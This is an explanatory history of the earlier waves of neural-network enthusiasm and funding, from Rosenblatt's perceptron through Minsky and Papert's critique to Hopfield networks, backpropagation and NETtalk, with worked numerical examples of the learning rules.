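# Earlier waves of neural-network hype and funding, and how the deep learning resurgence of the 2010s differs from them

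## What neural networks are and when enthusiasm for them rose and fell

A neural network is a computer program in which adjustable numbers link many simple units. A training procedure runs the program on examples and gradually changes the numbers until it gives the right answers, so nobody writes out rules for the task. The idea goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a simplified mathematical model of the nerve cell. Networks descended from that model now do most of what the public calls artificial intelligence (AI), from chatbots to translation. For much of the time in between, the approach was out of favour. Symbolic AI, a rival approach in which people write the symbols and rules that the machine follows, dominated the leading laboratories and the textbooks from the 1960s to the 1980s.

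Neural networks have drawn an influx of researchers, publicity and outside money at least three times: around 1960, from about 1986 to the mid-1990s, and since 2012. Support declined after the first two. Whether the third resembles them depends a good deal on what the networks of each period could do, and therefore on how they work.

### Units, weights and layers

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a single output. A large weight gives an input a large effect on the sum, and a negative weight reverses the direction of its effect. In the oldest designs, the unit compared its sum with a threshold and gave one output above it and another below.

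DARPA (1989), the US military's research agency, explained training in its *Neural Network Study* with one such unit wired to a light. The light should go on when two inputs add up to more than 0.5. On the first trial the sum is lower but the light is on, so a teacher adjusts the weights and the threshold. The adjustment is too large, and on the second trial the light stays off even though the sum exceeds 0.5. The teacher adjusts them again, and the light responds correctly on the third and fourth trials. On a graph with one input along each axis, the trained unit separates "on" from "off" along the straight line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5.

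A single unit can only separate categories with a straight line, and many categories can't be separated that way. Stacking units in layers solves this problem. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, describes the standard layout, in which an input layer receives the data, an output layer produces the response, and one or more hidden layers sit in between. Each hidden unit can draw its own line, and later units combine the lines into regions. According to DARPA, three layers are enough to form a region of any shape. However, layered networks can need a great many weights. Connecting every unit in a layer of 4,096 to every unit in another layer of the same size takes nearly 17 million connections, and training has to find a weight for each.

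The method that worked for the light fails when the network has a hidden layer, because the teacher can see that the final output is wrong but does not know what any hidden unit should have done. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *Between the Booms*, a column in Communications of the ACM, describes the difficulty as one of multiple paths: many routes connect input and output, each through several units, and it is unclear how to divide the correction among them. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented backpropagation as the answer in *Nature* in 1986. It calculates how fast the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts all the weights at once.

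### Backpropagation with numbers

An example network has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output. The inputs are 1 and 2, and the correct output is 1. The weights from the inputs to the hidden unit start at 0.4 and −0.2, and the weight from the hidden unit to the output starts at 1.2.

The forward pass starts with the hidden unit's sum, which is 0.4 × 1 + (−0.2) × 2 = 0. The unit then applies the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z is the sum. This smooth version of the threshold turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 0.5. The output is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is too low by 0.4. A common measure of the error is half the squared difference, here ½ × 0.4² = 0.08.

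The backward pass uses the chain rule of calculus to find how a weight affects the error. It multiplies the rates of change along the path from that weight to the error.

- The error changes with the output at a rate of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The minus sign means that raising the output lowers the error.
- The output changes with the last weight at a rate of 0.5, the hidden unit's value. The slope for that weight is therefore −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2.
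- The output changes with the hidden unit's value at a rate of 1.2, the old weight. The logistic function has a slope of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 at this point. Together these give −0.4 × 1.2 × 0.25 = −0.12 for the hidden unit's sum.
- That sum changes with each incoming weight at a rate equal to the input. The slopes are −0.12 × 1 = −0.12 and −0.12 × 2 = −0.24.

Each weight then moves against its slope, by an amount that the programmer scales with a step size, here 0.5.

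| Weight | Before | Slope of the error | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to hidden unit | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.46 |
| Second input to hidden unit | −0.20 | −0.24 | −0.08 |
| Hidden unit to output | 1.20 | −0.20 | 1.30 |

A second forward pass gives a hidden sum of 0.30, a hidden value of 0.574 and an output of 0.747. The error has dropped from 0.08 to 0.032. Training a useful network means repeating this over thousands or millions of examples, and different examples push the weights in different directions.

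The slope of the logistic function is never more than 0.25, and each additional hidden layer multiplies the correction by another such slope. Ten of these factors shrink the correction to less than a millionth of its size, unless large weights make up for it. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, name this "vanishing gradient" as an important obstacle to training deep networks before 2006, because the layers nearest the input hardly changed. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers, though Bianchini and colleagues note that researchers have never agreed on how many make a network deep.

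Convolutional networks matter in every later period. They slide small sets of weights, called filters, across an image, so the same few weights can detect an edge or a curve anywhere in it. Further layers do the same to the results, combining small shapes into larger ones. This takes far fewer weights than fully connected layers would need.

### What counts as hype, a wave or a winter

People in the field complained early of hype, meaning public claims that run well ahead of what anyone has shown the technology to do. Bernard Widrow, the engineer who directed DARPA's study, wrote in 1988 that extravagant claims cast "a dark shadow" over work he otherwise thought good and serious. The most useful check on hype is the number of fielded systems, those that customers use regularly. Looser counts make the technology look more successful than it is. The study's panels heard about 77 applications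 of neural networks, found many of them redundant, and picked 11 as typical of the state of the art, but an application on such a list may be only a simulation.

A wave is a period in which researchers, publicity and money enter the field together. A winter is a period in which funding, publications and the number of new researchers fall or stagnate. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web and Software Agents*, define an AI winter similarly, as a time of reduced funding, interest and progress, usually after unmet expectations. Progress is harder to measure than the number of researchers, papers, dollars or installed systems, because people disagree about it even in hindsight.

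Funding and interest need not move together. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* gives the usual account of a first AI winter in the 1970s, when government funding began to decline. Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, instead looks at membership of the special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists. The group grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the coldest years. Both accounts can be right, because membership measures interest rather than grants, and a few elite laboratories could have lost money while the field around them grew.

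That growth did nothing for neural networks, because the newcomers were joining a field that had defined itself around symbols and rules. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a third column by Haigh, reports that the approach was missing from the main AI textbooks of the period. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed it in two sentences. The market for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, began to collapse in the late 1980s, just as neural networks were starting to draw crowds. DARPA's figures put attendance at about 2,000 for a San Diego conference in June 1987 and about 750 for another in Denver that November. An "AI winter" is therefore a poor guide to how neural networks were faring in the same years.

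### The dates

For neural networks alone, the periods run roughly as follows.

| Years | State of the field | What marks the period |
|---|---|---|
| About 1957 to 1969 | First wave | Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early trainable classifier, attracts US military money and wide publicity |
| About 1969 to the mid-1980s | Long low | DARPA and most computer science departments favour symbolic AI; small groups carry on |
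| About 1986 to the mid-1990s | Second wave | Backpropagation spreads; conferences, start-up companies and government programmes multiply |
| Mid-1990s to 2011 | Second low | Interest moves to other learning methods, though banks use neural networks to read cheques |
| 2004 to 2011, within the second low | Small revival | A Canadian research programme supports a few groups; the name "deep learning" spreads after 2006 |
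| Since 2012 | Third wave | A neural network wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies begin to invest heavily |

Neural networks were mostly neglected in the years immediately before the third wave of enthusiasm in the 2010s. People who remember a decade of hype leading straight into that wave are probably thinking of the decade that began around 1986, which ended more than fifteen years before the 2012 contest. Haigh reports that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak, reached bottom around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. In Google's collection of digitised books, references to AI in 2010 were less than a third as frequent as at their peak and, Haigh notes, still falling. Both counts cover AI as a whole, and by then many neural-network researchers preferred to say "machine learning", but Haigh concludes that neural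 networks themselves also stayed marginal until the 2010s.

The 2000s did see some excitement. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe a research boom between 2000 and 2010 around the Semantic Web, a plan to label web pages so that software could reason about them, but this work grew out of symbolic AI. Late in the decade, projects to build brain-like computers also attracted large sums and headlines. These projects resembled neural networks more closely and may partly explain the mistaken impression, but the methods that won in 2012 came from the small revival.

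Other accounts date these periods differently. DARPA put the "wilderness years" at 1960 to 1980, although the perceptron was still attracting attention in 1960. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) describes a "neural winter" of about fifteen years after 1969 and a second from 1990 to the early 2000s. Bianchini and colleagues, following a standard textbook, begin the present wave in 2006 with a new training method. That is sensible for a history of ideas, but 2012 is the better date if the wave is measured by money and new researchers.

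Some of the disagreement comes from how enthusiasm is measured. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected 16 earlier charts of AI's ups and downs and rescaled each one so that its highest point became +10 and its lowest −10. The pooled curve shows a winter from 1995 to 2010. It summarizes how people have drawn the history, since a mild dip and a total collapse can both score −10, and some charts may have copied others. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) instead collected 106,278 papers on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI, and tracked the ratio of cited neural-network papers to cited symbolic-AI papers over time. This is stronger evidence, although the ratio also rises if symbolic AI declines while neural-network research stays level.

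Publication counts also make the second low less clear-cut. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) identifies two specialist journals, *Network: Computation in Neural Systems* and *Neural Network World*, that published a steady share of AI papers during years usually assigned to the second AI winter.

The end of the second wave is the hardest date to determine, but 1990 looks too early. According to IEEE Spectrum, neither symbolic AI nor neural networks were academically fashionable by the 1990s. But Haigh, who studied computer science at the University of Manchester in those years, recalls neural networks as new and exciting. Two of the seven members of Manchester's AI group worked on them in 1994, and its professor counted them as the most recent of the field's few "islands of success". One department is weak evidence, but Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's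 textbook, which soon became standard around the world, also gave neural networks their own chapter in 1995.

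## 1957 to 1971: the perceptron, military funding and the first loss of support

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, proposed the perceptron in 1957 as a model of how the brain recognises things. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funded research for the US Navy, paid for a machine to test it. The machine, called the Mark I, filled a room. Olazaran (1991) describes it in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved.

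The machine's "retina" was a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors, connected by fixed wires to 512 association units. Each unit could take signals from up to 40 sensors and switched on when enough of them were active. Rosenblatt's team laid these wires at random, partly because brain researchers of the time thought that fine nerve wiring was random, and partly to show that a learning machine did not need an exact plan. Only the last stage learned, using adjustable weights on the connections from the association units to eight response units, which added up the incoming signals. A small electric motor set each weight by turning a variable resistor.

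### The claims of 1958

ONR announced its support at a press event in Washington in July 1958, before the Mark I existed. Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulation on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704, a $2 million digital computer. The program received 100 pictures of a square, placed at random on the left or the right, and named the correct side 97 times. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, to talk, and to "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Future models were expected to recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly, though Rosenblatt called the translation step difficult.

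The demonstration supported very little of this. A perceptron grouped pictures by how many retina points they had in common. It could tell squares on the left from squares on the right because squares on the same side overlap, but it could not have separated triangles from squares of about the same size in random positions. Rosenblatt acknowledged this problem in print and afterwards blamed the newspapers, comparing them to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But he had also written in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas", so the reporters did not invent the enthusiasm. ONR wanted publicity too. Marshall Yovits, who managed the grant, told Olazaran that a government office needs press coverage to keep its public support.

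Researchers in symbolic AI also made extravagant claims but fared better, so such claims can't by themselves explain why perceptrons lost support. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the perceptron's best-known critic, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, according to IEEE Spectrum. The Conversation attributes an even bolder forecast to him, that a machine would have average human intelligence by the mid- to late 1970s. This closely matches a quotation in a 1970 *Life* magazine article, but Minsky denied the quotation.

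### The learning rule and its limit

Rosenblatt published a rule for training the response units in 1960. A unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches its threshold, and 0 otherwise. If the output is correct, nothing changes. If the unit outputs 0 when it should output 1, the trainer adds a fixed step η to the weight of every active input and lowers the threshold by η. If it outputs 1 when it should output 0, the trainer does the reverse. Each weight therefore changes by η(t − o)v, where t is the correct output, o the actual output and v the input on that connection.

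Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn "or", outputting 1 if at least one input is 1. The weights and threshold start at 0, the step size is 1, and the trainer presents the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) repeatedly in that order. The unit makes five mistakes.

| Inputs | Sum | Threshold | Output | Correct | New weights | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
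| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |

With both weights and the threshold at 1, it then gets all four pairs right. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that if any setting of the weights solves the problem, the rule will find a solution after a finite number of corrections. Minsky did not believe the theorem at first, but later expressed "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for having guessed it.

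The theorem is no help if no setting works. Changing one answer in the example is enough to cause this. "Exclusive-or" gives 1 if exactly one input is 1, so it differs from "or" only in giving 0 for (1, 1). Calling the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ, the four answers require:

- for (0, 0), 0 < θ
- for (1, 0), w₁ ≥ θ
- for (0, 1), w₂ ≥ θ
- for (1, 1), w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is larger than θ, which contradicts the last line, so no amount of training can find weights that satisfy every line.

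A network with a hidden unit can compute exclusive-or. In one such network, the hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and it connects to the output with a weight of −2. If the direct weights are 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, the sum for (1, 1) is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the output is correctly 0, while either input alone still gives a sum of 1. People in the field knew this early on. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins explained the exclusive-or problem, recommended additional layers, and noted that nobody had found a general way to train the hidden units.

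### Adaline, Minos and the attempts to train a second layer

Bernard Widrow, who later directed DARPA's neural-network study, and Marcian Hoff, a doctoral student, developed a learning rule at Stanford University in 1960, independently of Rosenblatt. Their unit, called Adaline for "adaptive linear neuron", measures the error before applying the threshold. If the correct answer is 1 and the sum is 0.2, the error is 0.8, and with a step size of 0.5 the weight of each active input rises by 0.4. Corrections therefore shrink as the sum approaches its target, whereas Rosenblatt's rule makes the same correction whether the error is small or large. Backpropagation later extended Widrow and Hoff's method to hidden layers.

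Widrow and Hoff also replaced Rosenblatt's motors with the "memistor", a resistor about a centimetre long whose resistance they adjusted by electroplating metal onto it or off it. An Adaline was the size of a small suitcase. The two founded the Memistor Corporation in Mountain View, California, the first company to sell neural-network hardware. It sold both Adalines and memistors, but Widrow told Olazaran that Adaline sales were never enough to support the business. Memistors were more popular because engineers could use them in many other kinds of circuits.

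The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract-research organisation in Menlo Park, built the largest machine of the period. Rosenblatt had visited SRI uninvited around 1959, looking for engineers who could make better adjustable weights. Charles Rosen and A. E. Brain took up the problem, first with a small ONR grant and then, from 1960, with a much larger US Army contract. Their machine, Minos, stored 6,600 weights in magnetic cores. It used 100 lenses instead of random wiring. Each lens projected a copy of the picture through a different photographic mask to pick out a particular feature.

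Its results were modest. In one test the group trained Minos on 75 slides of military map symbols, five versions each of 15 symbols. When the slide projector broke down after 75 passes, Minos was still making about five mistakes per pass. These mistakes were on the training slides, and it would normally have done worse on new ones. The group had put much of its effort into building hardware because it had no digital computer for simulations until June 1964.

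Both California groups tried to train more than one layer. Widrow's "Madaline" ran several Adalines side by side and took a majority vote of their outputs. If three out of five gave −1 when the answer should have been +1, the trainer corrected only the one of those three whose sum was closest to zero, which flipped the majority. This works because the voting stage is fixed, so the trainer knows how each Adaline's output affects the result. It stops working once the second layer has adjustable weights of its own. Widrow recalled that the group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Rosen said much the same of SRI: "We never solved that problem. That was most critical."

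Part of the trouble was the threshold unit. Its output jumps from 0 to 1 at one point and is flat everywhere else, so a small change to a weight usually does not change the output. This leaves no slope to follow back through the network during training. The smooth units used in backpropagation avoid this problem, but the groups of the 1960s built their machines with threshold units.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

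Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who joined MIT in 1963, spent several years working out what one trainable layer could and could not do. They published the results in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. Their motives were partly competitive. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), which Olazaran quotes, Papert admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research" and to believing that misguided projects were using up money and talent.

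Minsky and Papert's central concept was the "order" of a perceptron, the largest number of retina points connected to any one association unit. Without a limit on order, a perceptron could solve any such problem, because a single association unit connected to the entire retina could compute the answer. But perceptrons were appealing because they combined many small, local observations. Minsky and Papert therefore asked which problems a perceptron could solve if its order stayed small however large the retina was.

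Parity, the question of whether the number of active points is odd or even, was the worst case because at least one unit must take input from every point. With two points, parity is exclusive-or. The proof uses the fact that rearranging the points never changes the answer. If a perceptron of order k can compute parity, then averaging its weights over all rearrangements gives another perceptron that computes parity and whose weighted sum depends only on m, the number of active points. That sum is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. On a retina of n points, it must cross the threshold n times, once between each value of m and the next. A polynomial of degree k can do this at most k times, so k must be at least n.

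The connectedness problem is to decide whether the active points form one figure or several. Here too the required order grows without limit as the retina gets bigger, and on a 100-by-100 retina some units would need input from many hundreds of points. A related proof covers perceptrons whose units each take input from only a small circular patch. It uses four long figures that differ only at their two ends. The first figure is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces again. No unit takes input from both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the sum add up. Each change alone must raise the sum above the threshold, and both together raise it further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected. The contradiction is the same as in the four inequalities for exclusive-or.

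Minsky and Papert pointed out that ordinary serial programs solve both problems easily. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, or whether a complicated spiral is one piece. His reply is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but a weaker defence of it as a machine, because picking out an object from its background involves much the same difficulty and people do it constantly. Rosenblatt had acknowledged this difficulty in 1962, when he listed the separation of figure from ground among the "most baffling impediments" to progress.

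Minsky and Papert offered no such proof for networks with several trainable layers, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement, and allowed that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem. Block objected that no perceptron enthusiast regarded the one-layer machine as more than a first step. Widrow, whose group had been working on more elaborate networks, thought the mathematics was good but the conclusions were "pretty much irrelevant".

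### Whether the book ended the funding

In the standard account, *Perceptrons* ended research on neural networks. The Open University says only that people often credit the book with ending the generous funding for perceptrons. Minsky went further in a 1981 interview, saying that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, "but our book put a stop to those".

Olazaran's interviews, most of them from a research trip to the United States in autumn 1989, show that two of the three main groups left neural-network research years before the book appeared, so its publication could not have driven them out.

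| Group | What happened before 1969 | Where the researchers went |
|---|---|---|
| Widrow, Stanford University | Attempts at multilayer training failed, and by the mid-1960s Widrow had lost enthusiasm | Adaptive antennas and filters, using the same learning rule |
| Rosen, SRI | The Army contract ended in January 1966 | Symbolic AI and a mobile robot, Shakey |
| Rosenblatt, Cornell University | Requests for a large project failed | Stayed with perceptrons, alongside work on memory and astronomy |

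Rosenblatt also seems to have had trouble getting funding before the book came out. Marvin Denicoff, who handled AI grants at ONR, said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more funding "well before" then, and added, "that I know for a fact". A colleague at Cornell recalled instead that Rosenblatt received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, a provision in the Pentagon's budget for 1970 that restricted the Pentagon to funding research of direct military relevance. These are recollections, and the larger figure may include Rosenblatt's other projects, but the book is not the main cause in either account. Yuxi Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy* also concludes that most researchers had left before the book appeared.

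Minsky may still have contributed to the early departures, because his arguments circulated long before the book did. He had published some of them in 1961, debated Rosenblatt at conferences in what people remembered as a "great spectator sport", and served as a consultant to SRI. When the SRI group changed direction, it hired Bertram Raphael, one of Minsky's former students, to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Rosen still complained in 1989 that Minsky had "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Minsky himself may therefore have had more influence than the book.

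*Perceptrons* is an even worse explanation for the wider decline in government funding for AI in the 1970s, because a proof about one-layer perceptrons was no reason to cut funding for symbolic AI.

### Olazaran's account of how the argument closed

Olazaran uses the sociology of science to explain why so many people took theorems about networks with one trainable layer as a verdict on neural networks in general. On this view, scientists can always reinterpret a result, so evidence alone never ends an argument. An argument ends, or "closes", when one side has gathered so much support, in money, equipment, colleagues and students, that the other can no longer challenge it effectively. Afterwards the winners' interpretation looks like the only reasonable one. Olazaran concludes that the winning side's superiority results from closure and can't be its cause.

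Good evidence supports part of this. By the mid-1960s symbolic AI had the leading laboratories and the best access to computers. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of their influential 1963 collection *Computers and Thought*, on the grounds that progress there was "barely discernible". In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the lack of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. By then, earlier decisions about whom to support had partly caused that lack.

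But the theory goes too far in ruling out technical superiority as a cause. No one in the 1960s could train a multilayer network well, and the people who had tried hardest said so. Widrow's account is the strongest evidence because he had no stake in symbolic AI and never joined the field. His group applied the learning rule to antennas, where it worked, and other engineers soon used it to clean up signals on telephone lines. Rosen and Nils Nilsson, who led the theoretical work at SRI, also gave slow progress as a reason for stopping. They gave their accounts more than twenty years later, after successful careers in other fields, but Nilsson had already described the lack of an efficient training procedure in a 1965 book.

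Technical failure therefore seems the better explanation of why the researchers left, while Olazaran's account better explains why so few others replaced them. An unsolved problem can attract people as well as repel them, and Minsky and Papert had called this one important, but their readers generally treated it as settled. Papert later blamed "universalism", the habit of asking whether one mechanism could account for all of intelligence, which encouraged people to read a result about particular machines as proof that neural networks were "universally bad".

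### Few funders

Olazaran quotes an estimate by James Fleck, another sociologist of science, that DARPA (then called ARPA) supplied some 75 percent of US funding for AI in the ten years from 1964. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives no percentage but also reports that the agency provided most US support for AI from the 1960s. ARPA concentrated this money on MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon University, and later also on SRI.

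DARPA had far more money to spend than ONR. Denicoff put ONR's available funds at $40,000 or $50,000, while DARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. Project MAC, a DARPA-funded computing project at MIT, had $2.3 million a year and devoted about a third of it, over $750,000, to AI, with few specific objectives. DARPA's grants also paid for computers, which neural-network researchers also needed for simulations.

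With so few funders, an approach that DARPA passed over had almost nowhere else to seek support. Rosen recalled that the SRI group took one and a half to two years to sell Shakey to DARPA, because some of the people it had to persuade disliked perceptrons and knew the group's background. Rosenblatt stayed with perceptrons and did not get the large grant from either DARPA or the National Science Foundation. More money might not have helped. Yovits thought a bigger machine would have been "pointless" with the electronics of the day, and Denicoff doubted that large sums always make the difference.

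The favoured groups faced the same risk. The National Research Council notes that when DARPA's expectations changed, SRI's AI programme drew substantial criticism despite its achievements in planning and machine vision, and in the 1970s the agency cut off Shakey's funding.

Rosenblatt spent these years at Cornell working on a perceptron named Tobermory, after the talking cat in a Saki story. It was supposed to see, hear and speak, and its hardware filled a large room. By 1971 very little money was left. That July, on his forty-third birthday, Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident.

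## 1982 to 1988: new learning methods and a rush of researchers

When Rosenblatt died in 1971, neural-network research had lost most of its funding, but some researchers remained. Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, estimate that there were perhaps a few hundred worldwide in the early 1970s. By the end of the 1980s there were several thousand. A 1982 paper by the physicist John Hopfield drew other physicists into the field, and in 1986 backpropagation gave researchers a practical way to train hidden layers, which the groups of the 1960s had tried and failed to find.

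### Hopfield's network

Hopfield worked at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and Bell Laboratories. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) asked whether many simple neurons might together acquire useful abilities, just as many atoms can form a magnet although no single atom is one. He focused on the ability to recall a whole memory from a part of it. Given "& Wannier, (1941)", the system should produce the full reference to a physics article, ideally even with the misspelling "Vannier".

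Every unit in the network connects to every other, so there are no layers, and signals travel in loops instead of passing from input to output. In the simplest version, each unit has the value +1 or −1. At random moments, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and takes the value +1 if the sum is positive or −1 if it is negative. The weights are calculated directly from the patterns to be stored, without trial and error. The weight between two units is the number of stored patterns in which they have the same value, minus the number in which they differ.

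Hopfield showed that such a network must settle down, using a quantity that physicists would recognise as an energy:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs of different units. The sum counts each pair twice, so it is halved. When a unit changes, the energy changes by minus the change in the unit's value times the sum of its inputs. A unit only moves towards the sign of that sum, so every change lowers the energy. Because the number of possible states is finite, the network eventually reaches one where no single change can lower the energy further. The proof requires each weight to be the same in both directions.

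Suppose four units store the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). Units 1 and 2 have the same value, as do units 3 and 4, so those two pairs have a weight of +1. The other four pairs have a weight of −1. The stored pattern has an energy of −6. If the network starts at (+1, −1, −1, −1), unit 2 is wrong and the energy is 0. Unit 2 receives a total input of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and switches to +1, which lowers the energy by 2 × 3 = 6 and restores the pattern. The other three units already match the signs of their total inputs, so the network restores the pattern whichever unit updates first.

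The order of updates does matter from some starting points. The mirror image (−1, −1, +1, +1) also has an energy of −6 and is just as stable, although nobody stored it. A network that starts with all four units at −1 is two changes away from either pattern. It ends at the stored pattern if unit 1 or 2 updates first, and at the mirror image if unit 3 or 4 does.

In simulations of 30 units with five stored patterns, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90 percent of the time when at most five units started out wrong. A network can hold only about 0.15 patterns per unit before recall breaks down, so 100 units, with 4,950 connections among them, hold about 15. At that load, roughly half the patterns survived with fewer than five errors, and the rest drifted into something very different. Adding patterns beyond the limit makes all of them irretrievable.

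The network was not a very practical memory device, but it was appealing because the formula for E also describes the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism that physicists already had methods for analysing. *The recent Physics and Chemistry Nobel Prizes*, written after Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 physics prize, calls this connection a conceptual breakthrough. In the mailing-list thread *"Experienced" history of Neural Networks*, a colleague recalls that Hopfield's paper "re-ignited interest" in neural networks as a route to AI, although Hopfield cared mainly about biology.

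Stephen Grossberg, a mathematician who had worked on neural networks since the 1960s, disputes Hopfield's priority. In *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, he points to articles from 1967 to 1972 that contain the model Hopfield used in a 1984 sequel, and to his own work with Michael Cohen on a more general energy function. Cohen and Grossberg's 1983 paper on that function reached its journal in August 1982, four months after Hopfield's had appeared. Grossberg has a good claim to some of the mathematics, but Hopfield's short paper drew the physicists to the field.

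### The 1986 publications

Hopfield's network had no hidden units, so it did not solve the old problem of how to train them. Hinton and the biophysicist Terrence Sejnowski worked on that problem with the Boltzmann machine, a related network that had hidden units and whose units switched partly at random. It could learn, but it was slow, and backpropagation was both faster and simpler.

In 1970, Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the method of calculating slopes that underlies backpropagation, but he did not apply it to neural networks. Paul Werbos described its use for training models in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France each arrived at versions for neural networks before Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published theirs in *Nature* in October 1986.

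The 1986 work added a demonstration of what hidden units could learn. In one of the *Nature* examples, a network learned facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, such as who was whose aunt. The training data did not label anyone's generation or nationality, yet some of the hidden units came to represent them. This was a direct answer to Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgement" that several trainable layers would prove sterile.

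The method also appeared that year in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume work by Rumelhart, James McClelland and colleagues, which presented neural networks as a general theory of the mind. The books supplied a unifying theory that had been missing from the papers in a 1983 neural-network course at the University of Massachusetts, which a blog post from the software company Lexalytics describes as "a curious hodge-podge". According to the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, George Miller, one of the founders of cognitive psychology, called the approach the most important revolution in psychology in his day.

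Papert was less impressed. In *One AI or Many?*, he asked whether it was more remarkable that a network had learned exclusive-or at all or that it had learned it "so slowly and laboriously". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more basic objection in 1988. Anyone who can think that Mary loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Mary. A symbolic system explains this easily, because both thoughts contain the same symbols in a different order. The units of a neural network are linked only by weights, so a network could learn the first thought without being able to form the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks could at most explain how the brain implements symbol processing.

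Rumelhart and McClelland had already answered a similar criticism in 1985. They argued that the way a system represents information affects how long a calculation takes and how it deteriorates under strain, and that psychologists want to explain both. That is a good reason to study neural networks, but it doesn't explain the Mary and Paul example. Engineers could ignore the argument if the networks were useful.

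### NETtalk

The best-known evidence that they might was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. English spelling is a good test because its rules have many exceptions. For example, the "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have". In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987), Sejnowski and Rosenberg described moving the text past a window seven letters wide. The network has to give the sound, or phoneme, of the middle letter, using the three letters on either side as context.

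Each position in the window has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These connect to 80 hidden units, which connect to 26 output units. Twenty-one of the outputs describe how the mouth and throat produce the sound, and the other five mark stress and syllable boundaries. The program then chooses the phoneme whose description is closest to the output. Training has to set 18,629 numbers, including a threshold for every unit.

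Sejnowski and Rosenberg first trained their network on a transcript of a first-grade child talking informally. At first the network confused all the vowels with one another and all the consonants with one another, and seemed to babble. It then produced what sounded like made-up words, and after ten passes through the text a listener could understand it. After 50 passes it got 95 percent of the phonemes right on the 1,024 training words and 78 percent on the next 439 words from the same child. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also ran tests with a pocket dictionary.

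| Trained on | Tested on | Phonemes correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 words of a child's speech | The same words | 95% |
| 1,024 words of a child's speech | The next 439 words | 78% |
| 1,000 common words, no hidden units | The same words | 82% |
| 1,000 common words, 120 hidden units | The same words | 98% |
| 1,000 common words, 120 hidden units | Dictionary of 20,012 words | 77% |
| The same, then five passes through the dictionary | The same dictionary | 90% |

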